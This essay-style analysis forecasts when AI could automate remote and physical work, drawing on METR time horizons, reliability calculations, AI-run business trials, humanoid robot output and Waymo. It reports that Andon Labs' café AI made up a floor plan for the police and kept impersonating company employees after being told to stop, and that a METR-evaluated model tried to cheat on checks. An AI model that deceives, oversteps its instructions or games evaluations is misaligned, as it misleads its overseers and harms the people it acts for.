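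Employers could also make other jobs more like programming by recording calls, meetings and the reasons for decisions. They have more reason to do so now that an AI could use the records, and the change might take a few years rather than decades. But records would not shorten the wait for feedback. If a decision takes a year to show its results, an AI has to learn to make such decisions mostly from past cases and from skills it acquired elsewhere.

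## Whether AI can carry out long projects

If slow feedback makes long projects hard to learn, AI should do badly at them in tests. The evidence so far is mixed. METR gives models software tasks with clear instructions, and the length of task they can complete has doubled every few months. Other groups have put AI in charge of whole projects and small businesses, and it has done much worse. Forecasts depend heavily on whether AI's ability at messy work is some way behind METR's trend but improving at the same rate, or is improving more slowly.

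### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation finds the length of task a model can manage:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has a successful time, a researcher estimates the length.
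2. A model attempts each task about six times, with much the same instructions and tools, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the chance of success is 82% on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task.

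A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how long it can run. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide the problems among themselves. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

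### The trend and its upper limit

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and found faster growth, with the time horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Wiblin estimates that it has doubled about every four months since mid-2024.

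The figures in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, except the last, which comes from Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
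| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (measured) | Roughly 16 hours |

METR warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, because its tasks had become too easy for the best models. To fit the curve properly, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. It had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. As a result, its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

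METR has so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. When it left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a few machine learning problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. The time people take on a task also varies so much that METR thinks it has probably overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks.

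METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could still be biased if METR timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and AI would be improving faster than the trend shows.

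### From a day of work to a year

Models passed a horizon of one working day around January 2026, between GPT-5.2 at about 6 hours and Opus 4.6 at 12. If a working day is 8 hours and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait from then until models can manage a task of *t* hours is

*d* × log₂(*t*/8).

A month of work is about 167 hours, or 4.4 doublings from a day. A year is about 2,000 hours, or 8 doublings.

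| Doubling time | One month of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Early 2027 | Around the end of 2027 |
| 4 months | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 7 months | Summer 2028 | Autumn 2030 |

Even if growth returned to its original pace, models would be able to complete year-long tasks by 2030, about 15 years before Erdil's median estimate for full automation of remote work. Someone who agrees with Erdil therefore has to believe either that the trend will slow sharply or that it measures something different from most remote work.

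The extrapolation assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last, which hasn't always been true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed the easy range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years took less improvement than it seems. But the horizon kept growing quickly after models passed that range, which makes the recent pace more impressive. Nobody has measured how difficulty rises for tasks that take weeks or months.

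The extrapolation also assumes that year-long tasks resemble METR's, with complete instructions at the start and a program that can check the result at the end. Few jobs involve a year of work like that, because the goal usually changes along the way and much of the work is deciding what to do next.

### What METR's tasks leave out

METR doesn't think an eight-hour horizon means that AI can do a day of an employee's work. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

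Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that real tasks are often connected, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done one well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a software engineer may have to oversee projects for months or years, which is very different from finishing a job that takes a day or two.

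Programmers began delegating whole projects to AI as its time horizon on METR's benchmark grew, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. But the horizon does need a discount, because METR times people who are new to the code. If someone who knows the code needs only a tenth of the time, a 12-hour horizon shrinks to 72 minutes. Making up that factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace. Even a large fixed discount therefore delays the forecast dates by only a year or two.

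OpenAI has measured how well its agents do on real tasks from its researchers. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November update shows that agents still fail at some much shorter tasks.

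| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend. This rough calculation from four numbers would understate progress if researchers gave the agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

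Naam uses the same company's data to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He estimates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Benchmark extrapolations would give times 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Naam may be right about work that needs high reliability, but the gap hardly widens at 50% success.

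How well agents perform depends on more than whether a task involves code. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the code has to fit into large existing systems, which may explain why agents do worse on it than on METR's self-contained tasks.

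These are also tasks that a researcher has already defined. Between January and July, agents needed human help at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### AI in charge of projects and businesses

Wiblin collected results in July 2026 from tests that leave more of the decisions to AI.

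| Test | What AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produce single pieces of work from 44 professions | AI graders preferred the professional's work less than 5% of the time |
| AA-Briefcase | Complete a month of work in fields such as product management | The best model fully completed about 3% of tasks |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, against over $60,000 for a good human player |
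| Café in Stockholm | Manage a real café | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | Manage a real shop | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

Of these, GDPval has the most neatly defined tasks, which experienced professionals designed. People graded the first results, while AI graded the later ones and may score other AI's work more favorably. But less than a year earlier, AI graders still preferred the professionals' work, so the models must have improved a lot. GDPval doesn't test whether a model can work out what a client needs, because somebody else has already done that.

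AA-Briefcase leaves more of that to the model, which has to sort through thousands of files and balance the demands of different people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best and handled many parts of the work well, but it scored 3% because the model has to get everything right. A model that met each of 20 independent requirements 84% of the time would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. A model with a low score can therefore still do much useful work, though an employer would need someone to find the errors.

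The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. The projects took people about 29 hours on average. The best agent at the time produced work that a client would accept for only 2.5% of them. The result predates the coding agents of late 2025, so it is probably a poor guide to current models.

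In Vending-Bench 2, a model has to deal with suppliers, choose stock and set prices. A year before Wiblin's review, models were finishing with about $1,000, and by the time of the review they had improved tenfold. The best strategy, an odd one, involves bargaining until the stock is almost free, then selling only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Models rarely stop to work this out. Some newer models also earn less because their developers have trained them to be more ethical, so a lower score doesn't always mean less ability.

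The AI Village gives groups of models real projects. The models have raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, sold $200 worth of merchandise and recruited 39 participants for an experiment. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing and relied on people to rescue them. The 2026 models manage better but still spend too much time planning. The improvement is hard to measure because the organisers have kept changing the projects, the models and the software.

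Andon Labs has gone furthest by putting AI in charge of real businesses. Mona, the AI system that runs its Stockholm café, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. It also made up the floor plan in that application and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. It tried to get an alcohol licence by impersonating an Andon Labs employee, and after the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

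Luna, which is based on Claude and runs the San Francisco shop, handles daily operations fairly well, though it once ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the spare ones on sale. According to Wiblin, its biggest weakness is that it does almost no long-term strategic planning.

The losses alone are weak evidence that AI is a bad manager. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, San Francisco rents are very high, and nobody ran a similar café or shop under a human manager for comparison. The mistakes are stronger evidence, since few competent managers would invent a floor plan for the police. But both businesses opened and served customers, which would have been far beyond the models that lost track of their own projects.

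### Whether the gap is closing

Whether AI improves more slowly at messy work than at tidy work matters more than the size of the gap between them. Suppose the best models now have a 50% horizon of 32 hours on tidy tasks and 2 hours on messy ones. The first figure is close to Todd's estimate of 30–40 hours, which Naam reports, and the second is close to the estimate from OpenAI's data. The horizon on messy tasks would then have to double ten more times to reach a year of work.

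| Doubling time for messy work | AI can do a year of messy work |
|---|---|
| 4 months | Spring 2030 |
| 8 months | Summer 2033 |
| 12 months | Late 2036 |
| 24 months | Late 2046 |

If AI improves at messy work as fast as it does at tidy work, with a doubling every four months, the 16-fold gap adds only 16 months. If it improves a sixth as fast at messy work, the date moves close to Erdil's median for full automation of remote work. Two people can therefore accept METR's trend, agree about how good AI is at messy work today, and still give dates more than 15 years apart.

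The business tests can't show which doubling time is right, because their results don't convert into hours of work. Vending-Bench 2 balances grew tenfold in a year, while a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold. A tenfold rise in profit could take much more or much less improvement than an eightfold rise in task length, so the comparison doesn't show whether progress on messy work is keeping up. The graders' preferences in GDPval and the number of people at a park event have the same limitation.

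Epoch AI found evidence of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is hard to check. OpenAI's figures use the same unit as METR's, but they cover only seven months of short research tasks at one company.

METR has begun testing judgement directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

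Models did improve on the design task, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Two such ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another of METR's new measures, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. It uses neither fixed task lengths nor pass-or-fail scores. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, much of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so people were better value on larger budgets.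 The measure could cover open-ended research, but only where everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement.

Extending METR's original method to much longer tasks would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million. At the same hourly rate, 50 year-long tasks would cost more than $60 million. The results would also take at least a year, and if models' time horizons kept growing at the recent pace, they would be eight times as long by then.

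Companies could avoid most of this cost by using projects their employees have already finished and timed. Before testing any model, researchers would rate each project by how clear its goal was, how quickly feedback arrived and how many people it involved. Each new generation of models would then get the files the employees had at the start, and judges would compare the models' work with the employees' without knowing which was which. Researchers would calculate separate doubling times for the tidy and messy projects to see whether the gap was closing.

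Old records can't show how a client would have reacted if the AI had made a different proposal. Testing that requires live projects, such as Andon Labs' businesses, and human managers would need to run enough of them to distinguish the effects of the AI's skill from those of bad luck and high rents.

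## Whether AI can be made reliable enough

Time horizons are usually measured at a 50% success rate, but most companies need an accountant to get the books right far more often than that. High reliability is hard to reach in long jobs because errors compound. Suppose a job has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. The model completes the job only 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 99% of such jobs, it would have to get 99.99% of the steps right.

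### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's results. He supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If the 50% time horizon is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

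*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5), which is 0.32*h* at 80% success and about 0.015*h* at 99%.

In 2025 this formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. Ord took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that agents rarely recover after failing one. The formula has fitted data from newer models less well.

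| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | About 1.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Roughly 16 hours | About 5 hours | 3.1 hours |

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected an error in how it fitted the curve. The original estimate would have made the shortfall larger.

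### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The formula assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard for AI, but METR found that they weren't for GPT-5. On tasks close to the model's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Such differences are enough to produce a shortfall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other, harder half. Its overall 50% horizon is just under 5 hours, so Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is about 45 minutes, because the agent often fails the hard tasks even when they are short.

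Repeated runs confirm that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% of METR's sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a similar result from Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that requiring success on all four of four runs shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and Ord's formula held, the factor would be 4.

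Another explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change, and found that the rate fell over the course of a task for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord drops the assumption of a constant rate because of this result. If he is right, an agent that gets through the early part of a long project has a better chance of finishing than the original formula implies.

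But Zhao proved that a curve of success against task length can't show that the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the rate within each task is constant or rising. Zhao also found no evidence of a falling rate in METR's repeated runs. For five leading models in METR's older dataset, the runs suggested a rising rate, though this depends on assumptions that nobody can check with the data. Differences between tasks are therefore the safer explanation of the shortfall.

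Part of the shortfall may also come from METR's curve fitting, which is highly sensitive to rare failures on very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. Ord's formula would then predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, much closer to the fitted value.

Estimates from other methods differ by far more. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated that the best model's 80% horizon in early 2026 was only about 6 minutes for a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that his similar analysis gave horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's figure was low because it included tasks that nobody had timed, whose estimated lengths are often badly wrong.

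### How reliable AI has to be to replace staff

If an employer leaves an agent to work unattended, each success earns *v* and each failure costs *c*. This pays only if the success rate is above

*c*/(*c* + *v*).

If a failure costs as much as a success earns, an agent is profitable when it succeeds more than 50% of the time. If a failure costs 50 times as much, as a wrong payment or a deleted database easily could, the agent has to succeed more than 98% of the time. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) also says that some tasks require 98% reliability or more because errors are serious and hard to detect. People who see reliability as a bottleneck argue that much of the economy consists of such work, so AI could have long 50% time horizons and still replace few employees.

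Nobody knows the 99% horizon of today's models, meaning the length of task they can complete with 99% success. To measure it, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, and almost all of them would have to be free of design mistakes. If such mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. For Opus 4.6, the constant-rate formula gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while extending METR's curve gives about 20 seconds. Ord found that METR's curve and Hamilton's give 99% horizons that differ 20-fold, although the two curves fit the data about equally well.

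But if horizons at every success rate keep doubling every four months, even a very large gap adds only a few years. The table shows how much later horizons at higher success rates would reach a given length than the 50% horizon would.

| Success rate required | Delay with a constant failure rate | Delay with METR's curve for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 13 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 21 months |
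| 99% | 2 years | 3.7 years |
| 99.9% | 3.1 years | 5.6 years |

Someone who expects reliability to delay automation by decades must therefore believe that horizons at high success rates are growing much more slowly than the 50% horizon. So far the 80% horizon has nearly kept pace. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew about 12-fold and the 50% horizon about 16-fold.

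This evidence is weaker than it looks because METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not fully independent. It is also of little use for predicting 99% reliability, since a model could keep getting better at hard tasks while still making an occasional careless mistake on easy ones.

Ord makes a more pessimistic argument about scale. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That matches the scaling law for prediction error with *b* = 0.05. If compute keeps growing 4- to 5-fold a year, as it has recently, a millionfold increase would take about nine years. But failures at tasks have become rarer much faster than that. In Ord's formula, the failure rate per minute halves whenever the time horizon doubles. Reinforcement learning and better algorithms, whose effects the scaling law leaves out, have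 evidently helped a lot.

### Retries, checks and human error

People make mistakes too. METR cites research suggesting that they fail at one in every 100 to 200 trivial tasks. If they never noticed their errors, they would complete a 100-step job only 37–61% of the time. Offices function because people notice and correct their mistakes and check each other's work.

People may also be better than AI at recovering from mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. If they had failed at a constant rate per hour, their success rate would have halved every 1.5 hours, falling to 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord gives 6%, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. But he notes that combining results from people of different abilities would also make the success rate fall more slowly.

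An AI agent can also check and redo its work. Suppose it gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, checks every step and retries once whenever it finds an error.

| Errors that the check catches | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| All | 99% |

A good check thus helps as much as making the model a hundred times more accurate at each step. This is the best reply to the claim that long jobs require near-perfect models, and it helps explain why programmers could delegate whole projects to models that still made mistakes. Tests catch many of the errors in code, and the agent can then fix them.

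The calculation assumes that errors are random, so a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. For an agent that succeeds half the time, ten independent attempts would include at least one success 99.9% of the time. But the agent would fail a third of tasks like those METR gave GPT-5, however often it tried. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to 58%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%. To exceed that, developers have to make the model able to do the tasks it always fails.

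Retries also don't fix an error that nobody notices. An agent that writes five market forecasts can't run a test to pick the right one, and the employer may have to wait a year to find out which one was right. A second model can review the work, but if both models learned from similar data, they may overlook the same mistakes. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents unless there is evidence that they fail independently. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

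Models can also cheat on a check. In June, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. An employer who relied only on automatic checks might accept work that METR's reviewers would reject.

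### Direct measurements of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether reliability has kept up with average accuracy. They took 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran them on 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made some of the software tools fail, and asked the models how confident they were in their answers.

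Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. It rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the more open-ended research tasks. Trends in the separate measures differed widely.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated attempts | Little improvement |
| Coping with tool failures and changed formats | Already good in most models |
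| Coping with reworded instructions | Varied widely, with modest gains in the newest models |
| Average confidence matching average success | Clear improvement |
| Knowing which tasks it had failed | Better in customer service, no better on research tasks |
| Following rules on payments, identity and privacy | Far fewer violations in the newest models |

The slow progress in telling failures from successes matters most for automation. If an agent could reliably identify the one-third of tasks it always fails, it could pass them to a person and do the rest alone. If a model can accurately estimate that it is right 80% of the time but can't identify which cases it gets wrong, the employer has to check everything.

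The weak result for repeated attempts is harder to interpret. For a task that a model completes with probability *p*, Rabanser and colleagues define consistency as (2*p* − 1)². A model that always fails gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. As a model learns a task, its consistency falls before it rises, even though the model becomes more useful throughout. The researchers chose measures that don't depend on accuracy to find out whether failures were predictable. Their finding that reliability lags behind accuracy doesn't mean that models fail as often as they used to.

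The study also used one fairly simple agent program for each set of tasks and did not test the dedicated coding tools that programmers use. It is good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically make agents more predictable, but it can't show how quickly the 99% horizon is growing.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant but can't safely work alone. Coding tools spread as assistants before they were reliable. But the time people spend reviewing limits the savings, and it may not fall in proportion as agents' time horizons grow. METR points out that an agent with twice the time horizon may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes a person longer.

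## Whether physical work and institutions slow automation

Software alone can't lift a patient or repair a roof, however reliable AI agents become. Jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of US wages, and jobs that require someone to be there account for the other 54%. In-person jobs probably make up a larger share of workers than of wages, because many of them pay badly. At the start of 2025, about 46% of the US labour force worked in care and services and 13% in skilled trades and industry, according to Karger and colleagues. Some service workers could do their jobs by phone, but most have to be where the customer is.

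Automating physical work takes capable robots, factories to build them and time to install them. Employers may also need to get a regulator's permission and reorganise their work, which can slow the adoption of software as well.

### What general-purpose robots can do

Five million robots already work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most are arms that repeat a fixed set of movements. Work in homes, shops and hospitals varies far more, and manufacturers hope to automate it with general-purpose robots, most of them humanoid.

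Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids these companies make. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two counts of worldwide shipments, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000.

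The count of 22,000 comes from Counterpoint Research, which counted 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 55,000. Bank of America's researchers counted about 20,000 in 2025, according to *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times.

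Few of these robots do ordinary work. In the first half of the year, 34% went into entertainment and 27% into research and collecting training data. Only 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint considers factory and warehouse uses still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Robots do best when they repeat one task at one workstation. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that separates pieces of fabric for sewing with 97% success, as long as the garment and the fabric stay the same. Another completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without a mistake. The manufacturers reported both results. Even if the second is accurate, a robot that averages one mistake per 760 tasks, or about three per shift, could have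 a perfect run of that length. The general manager of the company that makes the sewing robots says they still can't run a whole production process without human help.

Reports conflict on how fast robots work in factories. Chi (2026) reports in *China's embodied intelligence is moving from stage to factory floor* that eight robots testing tablet computers reached 80–90% of human efficiency over more than 3,000 hours. TV Azteca's *Hacen Kung-fu pero fallan en las fábricas* (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, puts humanoids at about 20% of human speed. The figures may differ because the higher one is for a single station and the lower one is for humanoids in general.

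The success rates of robot-control programs vary widely across everyday tasks. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested these programs in simulation on new layouts, then retested them after a round of improvement.

| Simulated task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59% | 100% |
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86% |
| Fasten screws | 9% | 82% |
| Fold clothes | 41% | 59% |
| Plug in a charger | 11% | 23% |
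| Fill a pen holder | 5% | 14% |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

The gains on bowls and screws show that robots can learn some skills quickly. But a household robot that plugs in the charger one time in four isn't much use, and real homes are harder than simulated ones. Robots also tend to fail near the end of a job. In *X2Real* (2026), another simulated test, the model DreamZero completed under 5% of its tabletop tasks but scored 34 for progress, because it often got the early steps right and then failed at a final step that needed precision.

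Robot makers mostly attribute slow progress to a lack of training data. TV Azteca cites industry estimates that useful physical intelligence would require about 100 million hours of good data, and that only 500,000 hours exist. This gap could close quickly, since the 55,000 robots shipped in 2026 would record over 130 million hours a year if each worked 2,400 hours. Recording enough different kinds of work is harder, because data from a robot dancing in a theme park is of little use for training robots to work in kitchens.

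### From 55,000 robots to 100 million

If manufacturers build *Q* robots this year, multiply their output by *g* every year and no robots wear out, the number they will have built *n* years from now is

*Q* × (*g*^(*n*+1) − 1)/(*g* − 1).

The table starts from 55,000 robots in 2026.

| Growth in annual output | Years to 100 million robots | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 31 | 2058 |
| 50% a year | 16 | 2042 |
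| Doubling every year | 10 | Late 2036 |
| Tripling every year | 6.5 | Mid-2033 |
| Quadrupling every year | 5 | Early 2032 |

Output almost quadrupled in a year, according to Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026. Forecasters expect slower growth. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor* (2026) reports that Bank of America predicts shipments of 1.2 million in 2030, while the research firm IDC predicts 750,000. Both forecasts imply that output will roughly double each year from a starting point of 55,000.

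Robots wearing out hardly changes these dates while output is growing fast, because most of the robots are new. The starting figure matters more, since counting only the 18% of robots that go to factories and warehouses adds two and a half years to the doubling path.

On that path, the industry would be making about 50 million robots a year by late 2036, roughly half the number of vehicles carmakers build annually. At IDC's figure for the current average price, $29,600, they would cost about $1.5 trillion a year. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so spending that much on robots is possible if they are worth the price.

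A hundred million robots would still be a modest workforce. A robot that works 20 hours a day at 85% of human speed does the work of about three full-time employees, so a hundred million could replace about 300 million people, less than a tenth of the world's workers. At 20% of human speed, they would replace only 70 million.

Factories are unlikely to be the main constraint. Khaleej Times describes a Beijing plant that went from planning to production in four months and aims to make 500,000 robots a year by 2030. Demand is weaker than the capacity to make robots. Chinese governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related equipment in the first half of 2026, equal to almost a third of the $740 million that IDC estimates the whole industry earned. Output can't keep doubling for a decade on sales to governments and theme parks, so when robots automate physical work depends mostly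 on when they become useful enough for ordinary employers to buy.

This delay matters for milestones that include physical work, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, but it does not directly affect when remote work is fully automated.

### Seventeen years of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest record of any general attempt to automate physical work in public. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year, although Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

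Ordinary driving was easier to automate than the rare situations that a driver still has to handle properly, and these situations caused most of the delays. *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (Kenney, 2026) lists some that have confused Waymo's cars, including a police standoff, school buses and roadworks. A fleet meets such situations often. A situation that an average American driver encounters once in ten years, or about every 130,000 miles, would come up around 2,000 times in 270 million miles.

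Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to Fortune. The company now provides more than half a million rides a week. Its own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers, a figure Potter also cites in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The distance is still too short for a good comparison of deaths, since American drivers would cause only about three deaths over that many miles.

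Waymo's freeway service has gone less well. The company began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the freeway service on November 11, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

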